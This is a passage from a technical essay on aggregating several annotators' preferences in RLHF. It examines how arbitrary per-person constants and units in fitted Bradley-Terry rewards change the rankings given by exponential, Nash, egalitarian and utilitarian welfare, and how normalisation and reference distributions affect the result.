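2. Subtract 1 from Ann's rewards and 3 from Bob's. This turns (1, 4) into (0, 1), and turns B*'s (2, 3) into (1, 0).
3. These two are the same numbers with the names exchanged, so they tie. A therefore ties with B*.
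4. B gives Ann the same as B* and gives Bob less, so B* beats B, and therefore A beats B.

The argument doesn't use averages, so anyone who accepts the conditions has to pick A, however much they care about equality. It doesn't use rescaling either, so knowing the unit exactly wouldn't allow another rule.

Unlike the sum, the minimum requires knowing who is worse off but not the sizes of anyone's gains. It still selects B after any increasing transformation, provided everyone's rewards are transformed in the same way. Replacing all rewards by their logarithms, for example, changes the sum's choice to B (1.61 against 1.39) but leaves the minimum's choice unchanged. d'Aspremont and Gevers characterise utilitarianism and leximin, which is the minimum with ties broken by the next-worst-off person, using lists of conditions that differ essentially only in what information the rule may use. Under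 a common noise level, comparisons within each person reveal the sizes of gains, which the sum needs, but not who is worse off, which the minimum needs.

When people's units differ, a shared zero point adds nothing if nobody knows where it lies, as d'Aspremont and Gevers prove. For example, we can add 1 to everyone's rewards, triple Bob's, subtract 1 from everyone's, and divide Bob's by 3. Each step is either a common shift or a rescaling for one person. Ann's rewards end up unchanged but Bob's have gone up by 2/3, so common shifts and separate rescalings together produce separate shifts. If the zeros are known, Nash welfare passes the test even with separate units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cruder rule that also passes, which counts how many people fall below zero.

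Few welfare functions are available even when both levels and units are comparable across people. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that a rule must then be leximin or utilitarian, except perhaps in ties, if it meets conditions like those above, satisfies a minimal equity condition, and ignores people who are indifferent between all options. This excludes exponential welfare, whose rankings depend on the choice of common unit. Roberts (2006) makes a similar complaint about the whole programme in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, arguing that the feasible rules must still ignore a range of distributional issues when both levels and differences are comparable.

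These theorems also bear on why anyone would use a welfare function that takes one number per person. In 1980 Roberts derived something close to such a function by requiring unanimity, a form of continuity, and that the ranking of two options depend only on those two options. According to his theorem, there is a continuous welfare function such that society strictly prefers one option to another whenever the function is higher for the first. *Roberts' weak welfarism theorem* (Hammond, 2021) gives a counterexample to the original statement and a minor correction.

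### Separate constants act as weights

For exponential welfare one can calculate exactly what the unknown constants do. Replace each r_i by r_i + c_i:

(1/a) log( (1/N) Σ exp(a (r_i + c_i)) ) = (1/a) log( Σ w_i exp(a r_i) ) + constant

where

w_i = exp(a c_i) / Σ_j exp(a c_j).

The final constant is the same for every option, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest is exponential welfare with weights proportional to exp(a c_i) instead of the original equal weights of 1/N.

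In the example a = −1 and Bob's constant is 4, so his weight relative to Ann's is exp(−4), or about 1 to 55. The rule gives Bob almost no influence because his rewards make him look well off whatever happens, even though the formula appears to treat the two people equally.

The constant matters more the more the designer cares about the worst off. At a = −0.1, Bob's weight would be 67% of Ann's, and at a = −5 it would be about two billionths of Ann's. At a = 0, the utilitarian case, the weights are equal whatever the constants are. For positive a, a higher constant gives a person more weight instead of less.

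Setting c_i = (1/a) log w_i produces any positive weights w_i. So if the constants are completely free, exponential welfare passes the test for a pair of options only when no two people disagree about them. If Ann prefers A and Bob prefers B, some constants give Ann enough weight to decide the ranking, and others give Bob enough.

Egalitarian and Nash welfare have the same problem, although their constants don't work as fixed weights. Adding a large enough number to everyone's rewards except Ann's makes her the worst off under every option, so the minimum follows her preference. The product does too, because proportional changes in everyone else's rewards become negligible. Doing the same for Bob makes both rules follow his preference instead. Without further information about the zero points, all three rules are therefore reliable only where people agree, which is where a welfare function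 isn't needed.

### Why independence of a common shift is not enough

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park and colleagues compare their exponential rule with the rules of Zhong and colleagues. They call a rule "translation independent" if shifting the rewards doesn't change its choice, and "scale independent" if rescaling them doesn't. Exponential welfare is translation independent but not scale independent, and Nash welfare is the reverse. This matches the table if everyone's rewards shift by the same amount.

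The definition in their appendix is stricter because it lets the shift be any list of N numbers, one per person, which would allow adding 0 to Ann's rewards and 4 to Bob's. Exponential welfare with a ≠ 0 fails this stricter definition, as the example shows. The axioms single out the exponential family only if the shift is the same for everyone.

Comparisons leave N unrelated constants undetermined in the learned rewards, one for each individual, so a guarantee about a common shift covers only a small part of the identified set. That guarantee would be enough if the individuals' zero points were already aligned and only the position of the shared zero were unknown.

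Park and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they connect rewards to reported opinions. Here, people state a probability for each possible answer instead of choosing one, and a formula pools the probabilities. The pooled result matches exponential welfare if each person's reward equals the log of the stated probability plus a constant that is the same for everyone. Park and colleagues assume that everyone's rewards share a common bound and then treat the constants as equal in their proof, but a common bound doesn't guarantee this. If Ann's rewards for two answers are 0 and 1 and Bob's are 0 and 3, both have a minimum of 0, but their constants are 1.31 and 3.05. At a = −1, applying exponential welfare to the rewards themselves would give Ann 5.7 times Bob's weight. Pooling the probabilities weighs them equally because it sets their zero points by convention, making each person's probabilities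 add up to one.

Park and colleagues also write their rule without the logarithm, as the average of (exp(a r_i) − 1)/a, and note that the two versions have the same optimal policy because the logarithm is increasing. That is right if the policy simply picks the best response. With the usual KL penalty, however, the policy also depends on the distances between scores. In the version without the logarithm, adding the same constant c to everyone's rewards multiplies every distance by exp(a c). With a = −1 and c = 3, the distances shrink to 5% of their size and the policy stays much closer to its starting point. In the version with the logarithm, the same shift leaves the distances and the policy unchanged.

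Park and colleagues also mention that Nash welfare becomes translation independent if each person's lowest reward is subtracted before multiplying. This works even when each person's rewards shift by a different amount. But if A and B are the only options, Ann's lowest reward comes from B and Bob's from A, so both products are zero and the options tie. If a third option gives both people 0, B wins, but if it gives Bob −4 instead, A wins. The rule avoids Sen's impossibility theorem because its ranking of A and B depends on an option that nobody would choose.

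### Trajectory by trajectory, or person by person

So far A and B have been single outcomes. A policy produces many, and then the order of operations can matter. If W is the welfare function, Park and colleagues score a policy by the

average over x of W(r_1(x), …, r_N(x)).

Zhong and colleagues score it by

W(V_1, …, V_N).

Suppose a policy flips a fair coin between A and B, giving Ann a value of 3 and Bob a value of 1.75. The Nash welfare of these values is 2.29, which is better than choosing B for certain (2.24) or A for certain (2). If we instead apply W to each trajectory, the coin flip scores 2.12, the average of 2 and 2.24, and B is best. A random policy's score is then always an average of its outcomes' scores, so randomising can never beat the best outcome, but it can when we apply W to values. For example, under egalitarian welfare of values, the best mixture chooses A with probability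 1/7, which gives both people a value of 2.29, while B alone leaves Ann with 2.

Comparisons within a prompt determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. When W is applied to values, these constants reduce to one per person, because the policy doesn't choose the prompts and person i's value shifts by the average of that person's constants over all prompts. When W is applied to each trajectory, every prompt keeps its own constants, so exponential welfare has a different set of hidden weights for each prompt.

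In this example, two prompts are equally common, each has a response like A and a response like B, and the policy chooses one response per prompt. The table shows which choices maximize exponential welfare at a = −1.

| Constants added to Bob's rewards | W applied to each trajectory | W applied to values |
|---|---|---|
| None | B on both prompts | B on both prompts |
| 4 on the first prompt | A on the first, B on the second | A on both prompts |
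| 4 on the first, −4 on the second | A on the first, B on the second | B on both prompts |

In the second row, the constant on the first prompt changes the response to the second prompt, even though the rewards there are the same. This happens only when W is applied to values, because Bob then counts as well off overall and Ann gets priority on every prompt. An arbitrary constant in the rewards for poems could therefore change the answers to tax questions. In the third row, the constants average out to zero, so they don't affect values, but they still distort the choice on the first prompt when W is applied trajectory by trajectory.

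## Comparing the size of one person's gains with another's

Adding a different constant to each person's rewards doesn't change the utilitarian ranking, but measuring their rewards in different units can. In the running example, A is better than B by 2 for Ann and worse by 1.5 for Bob, so the sum favours A. At the standard noise level, Ann would pick A 88% of the time. If her answers were twice as noisy, she would pick A only 73% of the time, and a developer who fits the standard model would estimate her gap as 1 instead of 2. The developer would then choose B, although neither option has become better or worse for anyone.

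In general, suppose the log odds of person i's choices are k_i times the true difference in reward. The fitted reward is then k_i r_i plus a constant, and a developer who averages fitted rewards is maximising

Σ k_i r_i.

People who choose more consistently get more weight in the welfare function. Xing calls a uniform multiplier like this harmless. That is right for one person, but the multipliers don't cancel when rewards are compared between people. In the example, B wins whenever Ann's multiplier k is less than three quarters of Bob's.

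### The case for treating consistency as intensity

The usual set-up, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, has a single link function for the whole population of annotators. An argument for adding up the resulting rewards would go like this:

1. The log odds of a person's choice are proportional to the difference in reward.
2. The factor of proportionality is the same for everyone.
3. So two people with the same log odds have equally large differences in reward.
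4. Equal differences count equally, whoever has them.

The group should therefore choose the option with the larger sum of log odds in its favour.

Anyone who accepts the Bradley-Terry model and utilitarianism already accepts steps 1 and 4, so the argument depends on the equal factor in step 2. The equal factor could be a factual claim that everyone's judgement is equally noisy relative to what they have at stake. Comparisons can't confirm that claim, because they reveal only the product of k and the gap. It could instead be a definition, on which the size of a preference is how reliably the person acts on it. A definition can't be false, but this one makes step 4 harder to defend, because we would need a reason to give a preference more weight when the person acts on it more reliably.

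### Just noticeable differences

One old way to compare gains between people is to measure utility in "just noticeable differences" (jnds). Psychologists define a jnd as the smallest change that a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, trace the idea of using it as a unit of utility to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

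Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the better option 75% of the time when k times the gap is log 3, or about 1.10. One jnd is therefore a gap of 1.10/k, and a person's gap in jnds is k times the true gap, divided by 1.10. The fitted gap is k times the true gap, so it differs from the gap in jnds only by a factor of 1.10, which is the same for everyone. A developer who assumes equal noise and averages the rewards is therefore following Edgeworth's proposal, perhaps unknowingly. When Ann answers half as consistently, her preference for A is 0.9 jnds and Bob's preference for B is 1.4.

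Economists have since tried to derive the proposal from weaker assumptions. *Bentham or Bergson?* (Ng 1975) uses a majority criterion, under which society should prefer one option to another if at least half the people noticeably prefer it and nobody noticeably prefers the other. With two people, society should then accept a change in which Ann gains slightly more than one just noticeable difference (jnd) and Bob loses slightly less than one, and reject a change in which Ann gains slightly less than one and Bob loses slightly more. If social welfare varies continuously, it must therefore stay the same when Ann gains exactly one jnd and Bob loses exactly one.

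Argenziano and Gilboa object that this criterion lets society take things from people as long as they don't notice. They propose an axiom called Consistency, under which society strictly prefers a change that affects only one person's bundle of goods exactly when that person does. Society also has its own threshold, below which it treats two allocations as too close to rank. If Ann's utility rises by exactly one jnd and nothing else changes, society's utility must rise by exactly one of its thresholds, and the same holds for Bob. Social utility is therefore a sum of individual utilities, each weighted by the inverse of that person's jnd, at least for changes in whole jnds.

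Without the requirement that society be no more sensitive than the individual, the axiom would allow many other weights and also rules that aren't sums. The proof also needs changes that affect one person at a time. These are easy to find when society is dividing up bread, but people who share a policy generally get the same responses. To apply the result to a shared policy, one has to assume that society would treat such changes in the same way if they were possible.

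Argenziano and Gilboa defend the just noticeable difference (jnd) as a unit with two examples. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres from the door, while other drivers may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearest parking space. A dollar makes a noticeable difference to someone who is starving but not to someone who spends $500 a day. In their counterexample, a connoisseur perceives many jnds between a fine wine and an ordinary one but a layperson perceives hardly any, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. They find this unfair because the layperson could have learned to appreciate good wine, and they suggest counting jnds over a whole lifetime, including those that education would create.

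### Careless, careful and second-language annotators

In these examples sensitivity roughly tracks need. With annotators it may track something else.

Suppose first that Ann is a careless annotator who answers 40% of questions at random, and that her true gap is 2. She then picks A 73% of the time, and her fitted gap is about 1. However strong her preference, at least 20% of her answers go against it, so her fitted gap can't exceed log 4, or about 1.4. A true gap of 5 gives a fitted gap of about 1.4. Her strong preferences shrink by a larger factor than her mild ones, so multiplying all her fitted gaps by the same number would not correct them.

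Someone who answers inconsistently may not have much of a preference to count. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats an annotator's inconsistency as a diagnostic of whether a preference is valid. That seems reasonable when the annotator has no settled view on a question, but not when they are tired or the options are hard to compare. For example, inconsistent choices between health insurance plans can be costly mistakes (Si 2026, *Is Complexity the Problem?*).

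Bob picks B 82% of the time, which fits either a true gap of 1.5 with ordinary care or a true gap of 0.5 with three times the usual care. If he is a careful annotator with weak feelings, as in the second case, the true sum favours A by 1.5, but the fitted sum is the same as before. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two kinds of error. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the choice frequencies are about the same, the model assigns both improvements about the same importance.

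If careless and careful people were spread evenly across opinions, none of this would matter much in a large group. The average of k times the gap equals the average k multiplied by the average gap, plus their covariance. When consistency is unrelated to opinion, the covariance is near zero and the sum keeps its sign.

The covariance may not be near zero when some annotators work in a second language. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators do, and each prefers A, the more plainly worded response, by 2. The other 60 each prefer B by 1, so the true total favours A by 20. If the same reading difficulty that leads the second-language group to prefer A also makes its answers half as consistent, its fitted total falls from 80 to 40 and B wins by 20. Neither more data nor more annotators recruited in the same proportions would correct this.

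Something similar happens when a "party" is a group instead of a person, as Zhong and colleagues allow. Si points out that a 60% share for A could mean that everyone picks A 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always pick A and the rest never do. Pooling the party's choices gives a fitted gap of 0.4 in both cases. A divided party therefore looks like one with weak preferences, and it loses influence to a united party even if its members feel just as strongly.

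Response times don't provide a shared unit either. *ResponseRank* compares them only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, because some people generally answer faster than others.

### Equal range and equal variance

Another approach is to rescale everyone's rewards so that some measure of their spread is the same. If Ann's carelessness multiplies all her log odds by the same number, this number cancels when a developer divides her rewards by their spread. (Random answering on 40% of questions doesn't cancel completely, because it compresses large gaps more.)

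Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then add up the results. The utilities represent choices between lotteries, which Bradley-Terry rewards need not do. Dhillon and Mertens show that this is the only rule satisfying a weakened version of Arrow's axioms. They mainly relax the requirement that society rank A and B using only information about A and B, so that the strength of preferences can count.

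If we relax it and there are only two options, the rule counts how many people prefer each one, because everyone who isn't indifferent has a gap of exactly 1. With more options, the result can depend on ones that nobody would choose. Suppose a third option, C, gives both people 0, and a fourth, D, gives Ann −1 and Bob −5, so both rank D last. The table shows what A's advantage over B is worth for each person under each convention when Ann answers half as consistently as Bob.

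| Convention | Ann | Bob | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | +2 | −1.5 | A |
| Equal noise | +1 | −1.5 | B |
| Equal range over A, B, C | +0.50 | −0.60 | B |
| Equal range over A, B, C, D | +0.40 | −0.20 | A |
| Equal variance over A, B, C | +1.22 | −1.46 | B |
| Equal variance over A, B, C, D | +1.04 | −0.53 | A |

Under equal range, adding D stretches Bob's scale more than Ann's, so his preference between A and B counts for less. Bob could get B back by pretending that he minds D no more than C. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that always leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes has both problems unless it makes somebody a dictator.

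Equal variance comes from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly discuss how to weigh moral theories against each other, but regard their arguments as relevant to people too. They aim for "equal say", which they define precisely in two ways. Variance is the only measure they can derive from reasonable assumptions under both definitions.

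One objection to equal range is that it depends only on each person's highest and lowest scores. Suppose Ann and Bob score 100 responses. Ann cares only about politeness, so she gives half of them 0 and half 1. Bob gives one response 0, one 1, and the other 98 scores between 0.45 and 0.55. Under equal range, Ann's preference for a polite response is at least ten times as large as any preference Bob has among those 98, so she gets her way almost every time they disagree. Dividing by the standard deviation instead raises Bob's largest gap among the 98 to about two thirds of Ann's.

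Variance, however, requires a probability for each option, and the table gives all options equal probability. If D has a probability of 1% and the others share the rest equally, B still wins under equal variance, but at 2% A wins. Equal range ignores probabilities, so D counts fully if it is possible. That makes range awkward for language models, where almost any string of text is possible and nobody has compared the worst ones. Variance is easier to estimate from a sample, but someone has to choose what to sample from.

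Another decision is whether to normalise each prompt separately. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that normalising within each set of options can produce cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. It also treats each person as caring equally about every prompt, so Ann's preferences about medical advice would have the same spread as her preferences about poems. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to normalise across all the decisions that might arise, although they admit this is much harder in practice.

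Both conventions exaggerate weak preferences. If Bob barely cares which response is chosen, dividing by his small range or standard deviation makes his mild preferences count as much as other people's strong ones. Giving everyone equal say might still be fair, as one vote each is, but it doesn't measure how much each person stands to gain.

Whitfill and Slocum use a form of variance normalisation. They asked five annotators how much they would pay for a better response, collected more than 25,000 answers, and propose dividing each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation. They take the single peak in the combined distribution as a sign that the annotators' scales are not seriously mismatched. This is weak evidence, because the division gives every annotator the same spread even if some feel more strongly than others. This matters less for their purpose, which is to learn one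 developer's preference.

### Limits on the parameters

A third convention comes from learned reward models. Suppose person i's reward is a weighted sum of features, r_i(x) = θ_i · φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of x and θ_i lists the person's weights. Theorists often assume that the length (the norm) of every θ_i is below or equal to a fixed limit. This keeps estimates finite but doesn't give people a common unit. For example, a limit of 2 leaves weights of length 1 unchanged and halves weights of length 4. The limit affects only people whose answers imply large gaps in reward, whether they care a lot or are just very consistent.

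Giving every θ_i the same norm would fix the units, but the result would depend on how the developer measures the features. Suppose Ann cares only about accuracy and Bob only about brevity, and both of their weight vectors have norm 1. If the length feature counts hundreds of words, each extra hundred words lowers Bob's reward by 1. If it counts single words, each extra word lowers his reward by 1, so his rewards become a hundred times larger relative to Ann's. In a neural network, the features come from training, so nobody chose their scale.

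Equal length is a special case of equal variance. The variance of person i's reward is θ_iᵀ Σ θ_i, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If the features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, this is the squared length of θ_i, so the two conventions agree. Otherwise, equal length gives equal variance under an unstated feature distribution that differs from the one used to compute Σ.

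### Can choices identify intensity at all?

Many economists would say the search for the right unit is hopeless. Tripling Bob's rewards reversed the utilitarian ranking. In an example from Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, tripling every utility in one of two populations also reverses it, without changing anyone's choices. They conclude that choice data can never identify preference intensity and that the scale is entirely up to the planner or analyst.

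They also explain why a theorem by John Harsanyi doesn't help compare the size of people's gains. If the planner and everyone else rank lotteries by expected utility, and the planner agrees with any ranking that everyone shares, the planner must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't establish that the weights are equal. Tripling someone's utilities and cutting their weight to a third gives the same ranking, so "equal weights" means nothing until somebody fixes the units of each person's utility.

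Argenziano and Gilboa conclude that choice data alone are enough to compare gains across people. This conflicts less than it seems to with Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, because the people in their example never make mistakes and so have no jnds to count. When people do make mistakes, we can infer from their choices that Ann's gain is 0.9 jnds and Bob's loss is 1.4, but not that a jnd matters equally to both. Argenziano and Gilboa get that from the Consistency axiom, and they acknowledge that some assumption about different people's jnds is necessary.

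A third position is that preferences can at least show which units are possible. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, count utilities as comparable if some change to the outcome, in any amount t, raises everyone's utility by exactly t. Money plays this role if everyone's utility is linear in it. If no change could make everyone better off at once, people have no common unit. When several units exist, each usually gives a different utilitarian ranking. For preferences over lotteries, Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and Nash welfare are all sums of comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. Choosing among the units takes further economic or moral judgement. They don't claim that any of the units measures what people feel.

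Even if the unit is a matter of judgement, a developer who fits everyone with the same noise level and averages the results has already chosen one, and it gives inconsistent people less weight. The best reply to the economists is therefore that an explicit convention is better than an implicit one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow for this use of normalisation, as a way to reach an equitable agreement between people even if there is no fact about how their utilities compare. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey would answer that a planner who imposes a scale can't claim to maximise average utility in any meaningful sense. That seems right, but a developer can keep the convention without making that claim, and describe it as giving people equal say or as counting everyone's just-noticeable difference equally.

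An explicit convention also lets other people check how much the result depends on it. In the example, A wins if a unit of Ann's fitted reward is worth at least 1.5 times as much as a unit of Bob's, and B wins otherwise. Someone who knows that Ann was working in her second language can argue about whether 1.5 is too high.

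## Choosing a zero point and a reference distribution over trajectories

Even if Ann's and Bob's rewards share a unit, a developer still has to decide where zero lies for each of them. Comparisons don't determine these zero points, and the choice can affect every rule discussed so far except the utilitarian mean. Developers commonly measure rewards against a reference distribution, which is a fixed distribution over trajectories, such as an existing model's distribution over responses.

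Researchers use the word "reference" for several things. It can mean a statistical baseline, which replaces a value nobody can estimate with a difference we can estimate from comparisons. It can mean a moral zero, from which the developer measures each person's gains. It can also mean the starting policy in a KL penalty. The same distribution often serves all three purposes, so they are easy to confuse.

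The starting policy is the easiest to set apart because it has nothing to do with anyone's zero point, but it can still decide the outcome. In the running example, option A gives Ann a reward of 4 and Bob 1, while option B gives them 2 and 2.5. At a = −1, B's exponential welfare is higher by 0.57. With β = 1, the final policy chooses B 64% of the time if the starting policy gives each option 50%, but only 16% of the time if the starting policy gives A 90%. The penalty in effect adds its weight times the log of the starting probability to each option's score, so people who liked the starting policy's behavior have an advantage that isn't in the welfare function.

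### A baseline makes a policy's value estimable

Ann's value for a policy includes the unknown constant b, and so does her value for the reference. The difference between them doesn't:

(V(policy) + b) − (V(reference) + b) = V(policy) − V(reference).

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build an algorithm on this difference. They fit a reward by maximum likelihood and keep every other reward that explains the comparisons almost as well. For each policy they find the smallest advantage over the reference that any of these rewards allows, and they choose the policy for which this smallest advantage is largest:

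maximise over policies: min over r of ( V(policy; r) − V(reference; r) ).

They need the reference because their data limit the error in reward differences but not the error in the reward of a single trajectory. If only one reward were possible, subtracting V(reference) would not change the ranking of policies, since V(reference) would be the same for all of them. The subtraction matters here because the least favourable reward can differ from policy to policy.

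Suppose Ann's reward depends on whether a response is in English, with weight w₀, and on how much detail it has, with weight w. Every response is in English, so comparisons can't identify w₀, and suppose the developer allows any value from −10 to 10. The estimate of w is 0.5, give or take 0.6. The reference is a plain response, which has detail 0, and a detailed response has detail 4.

The table shows each response's worst-case score. In the rectangular set, but not the elliptical one, w₀ and w can be at their extremes at the same time.

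| Response | Ellipse, no baseline | Rectangle, no baseline | Either set, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Detailed | −8.28 | −10.4 | −0.4 |

With the baseline, the plain response ranks higher, because Ann might slightly dislike detail. Without it, the elliptical set ranks the detailed response higher. The detailed response's worst case is then 2 − √(10² + 2.4²), where 10 comes from English and 2.4 from detail. The uncertainty about English is so large that the uncertainty about detail barely changes the worst case, so the method is no longer cautious about the only feature that matters. The rectangular set gives the right order even without a baseline, but statisticians often use ellipses because they follow from the usual estimates of error.

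According to Zhan and colleagues, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use an ellipse for rewards that are linear in the features. For these rewards, the reference distribution can be replaced by its average features, the reference vector. A policy's advantage is the dot product of the weight vector and the gap between the policy's average features and the reference vector. A feature with the same value on every trajectory contributes nothing to this gap.

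Limits on the reward create another hidden reference point. Zhan and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum. If the developer allows every shifted copy of a reward that stays within these limits and uses no baseline, the worst case is the copy in which the lowest-reward trajectory has reward 0. The method then measures every value relative to that trajectory, although nobody chose it as the reference.

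The baseline also guarantees that, with high probability, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference, provided the reference is one of the available policies. The reference has an advantage of 0 over itself under every reward, so the chosen policy must have a worst-case advantage of at least 0 over the set of rewards, which contains the true reward with high probability. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that supplied one side of each comparison as the reference, which guarantees a policy at least as good as that source of data.

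### Subtracting before or after aggregation

This works for one person. With several people, the developer can subtract the reference either before or after combining their rewards.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park and colleagues do both, in different algorithms. When they train a separate policy for each person, they subtract that person's own average reward under a reference, which can differ between people. When they train one policy for everyone, they first combine the rewards with exponential welfare W and then subtract the reference's average:

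maximise over policies: min over r of ( E_policy[W(r_1, …, r_N)] − E_reference[W(r_1, …, r_N)] ).

Adding the same constant c to everyone's rewards raises W by c for every trajectory, so both averages rise by c and their difference stays the same. Adding a different constant c_i to each person's rewards changes the implicit weights in W, so the two averages generally change by different amounts.

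The alternative is to subtract each person's own baseline first:

E_policy[W(r_1 − b_1, …, r_N − b_N)], where b_i = E_reference[r_i].

Now every c_i cancels, because it appears in both r_i and b_i. Suppose the reference distribution gives A and B equal probability and a = −1. The table gives each option's score under both methods.

| Constants added | A, subtract after | B, subtract after | A, subtract before | B, subtract before |
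|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.29 | +0.29 | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| 4 to both people | −0.29 | +0.29 | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| 4 to Bob only | +0.85 | −0.85 | −0.22 | −0.47 |

Subtracting the baselines afterwards selects B, but adding 4 to Bob's rewards changes the choice to A. Subtracting them beforehand selects A in both cases, so the result doesn't depend on arbitrary constants in the fitted rewards. A still isn't necessarily the right choice. Ann's baseline is 3 and Bob's is 1.75, so counting gains from the reference gives her 3.5 times his weight, and a different reference would give different weights.

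Beating the reference in aggregate doesn't guarantee that each person does at least as well as under the reference, either. With no constants added, B scores higher than the reference on Park and colleagues' objective, although B gives Ann 2 and the reference gives her an average of 3.

### A zero point hidden in the features

The assumed form of the reward, rather than the reference, therefore fixes the individual constants in their model. Person i's reward is θ_i · ψ(x), where θ_i contains the person's weights and ψ(x) contains the features of trajectory x. This form has no separate constant for each person, so a trajectory whose features are all zero has a reward of 0 for everyone.

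This makes the zero point depend on how the developer, or the network, measures the features. Suppose Ann cares only about accuracy and Bob only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Response A has accuracy 4 and warmth 1, and response B has accuracy 2 and warmth 2.5, which gives the usual rewards. If the network records every response as 4 units warmer, Bob's rewards become 5 and 6.5. His comparisons stay the same, but exponential welfare at a = −1 switches from B to A. In general, adding a vector v to everyone's features adds θ_i · v to person i's rewards, which is a different constant for each person unless their weights agree.

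If a feature has the same value for every trajectory, its weight is a free constant for each person, as with the English feature. Park and colleagues limit the length of θ_i, which restricts that constant but doesn't determine it.

The proof of their guarantee for the combined reward does not account for this problem. It assumes that the error in differences of exp(a r) is at most some finite multiple of the error in reward differences, but no such multiple exists. For example, when a = −1, raising the reward from 0 to 1 lowers exp(−r) by 0.63, while raising it from 1 to 2 lowers exp(−r) by only 0.23. Two profiles can therefore have the same reward differences for every individual but different gaps in the combined reward.

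One could repair the argument by assuming, as Zhong and colleagues do, that the compared pairs vary in every direction of the feature space. Comparisons would then determine all of θ_i, and with it the level of each reward relative to the chosen features. These levels would still depend on where the features have their zero, so the guarantee would cover estimation error but wouldn't justify the zero point.

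### From what point should gains count?

In John Nash's theory of bargaining, the zero point is what each person would get if they failed to reach an agreement. The solution maximises the product of their gains over this fallback.

In the running example, B wins if the fallback gives both people 0. A wins instead if Bob's fallback drops below −0.5, for example to −4, or if Ann's rises above 2/3. Either change improves Ann's position relative to Bob's and shifts the choice to A, which she prefers.

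This makes sense for negotiators, since someone with a good alternative can walk away, but it is harder to defend for a shared AI system. Suppose the question is about medicine, and Ann has a good doctor while Bob has none. Ann's fallback is higher, so the product gives more weight to the person who needs the system less. People who live with a public system usually haven't negotiated over it and often can't leave, which weakens the reply that Ann won't support a system that does little for her.

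To compare the candidates, we add options C and D from the discussion of units. C gives both people 0, and D gives Ann −1 and Bob −5. We assume that C is no answer and that the current model gives B half the time and C half the time. The table shows which of A and B has the larger product of gains for each candidate.

| Reference | Zero for Ann, Bob | Gains under A | Gains under B | Nash picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
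| Status quo without a model (C) | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 2, 2.5 | B |
| Current model (B or C) | 1, 1.25 | 3, −0.25 | 1, 1.25 | B |
| Data distribution (A to D equally) | 1.25, −0.375 | 2.75, 1.375 | 0.75, 2.875 | A |
| Each person's worst outcome (D) | −1, −5 | 5, 6 | 3, 7.5 | A |

In each row, egalitarian welfare and exponential welfare at a = −1 give the same winner when applied to the same gains. Under utilitarian welfare, A wins regardless of the reference.

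The data distribution is the easiest of these references to estimate. The developer can average over the sampled trajectories, and Zhan and colleagues show that this adds only a small error, which shrinks with more samples. But the data distribution is hard to justify as a moral zero, because it depends on which responses somebody chose to show the annotators. If D were left out, the averages would be 2 for Ann and about 1.17 for Bob. A would then leave Bob below his zero, and B would leave Ann exactly at hers. Variance normalisation has the same weakness.

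Using the current model as the reference lets people judge whether a new policy would improve on what they have. But it also gives the option deployed first an advantage that Ann's and Bob's rewards don't explain. If the developer deploys B first and then uses it as the next reference, moving to A counts as a loss of 1.5 for Bob. If the developer deploys A first, moving to B counts as a loss of 2 for Ann.

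The status quo without a model is closest to Nash's idea of failed talks. To estimate gains from it, we would need annotators to say whether they prefer a response to no response, and standard comparisons between two responses don't provide this information. People's alternatives to the model also differ, as Ann's and Bob's access to a doctor did, and a single "no answer" option hides those differences.

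Park and colleagues mention each person's worst outcome as a baseline for Nash bargaining. Its one technical advantage is that nobody can fall below it. For a language model, though, the worst outcome would be some terrible text that no annotator has seen, so the developer would have to rely on the reward model where it has the least evidence.

The best reference depends on the purpose. The data distribution is the natural choice for estimation, but a fallback that people could actually end up with is easier to defend as the baseline for measuring gains, even though its value is harder to learn.

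### When somebody loses

The product of gains stops making sense when gains are negative, as with negative rewards. For example, if the reference gives both people a reward of 5, the product is larger for C than for A or B, although both people like C less than A or B.

One remedy is to allow only policies that leave nobody below the reference. This fits the bargaining interpretation, but it gives everyone a veto. If A and B are the only options and the reference is a coin toss between them, any other mixture makes Ann or Bob worse off, so only the coin toss is allowed. In a large population, almost every change will make somebody worse off.

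The veto is less strict if it applies to a person's value instead of to each trajectory. Take the current model as the reference again, with values of 1 for Ann and 1.25 for Bob. Choosing A alone leaves Bob 0.25 below his reference value. A policy that chooses A with probability 1/6 and B otherwise gives gains of about 1.33 for Ann and 1 for Bob. The product of these gains is about 1.33, compared with 1.25 for B alone. The best mixture therefore includes A, even though A would fail the veto by itself.

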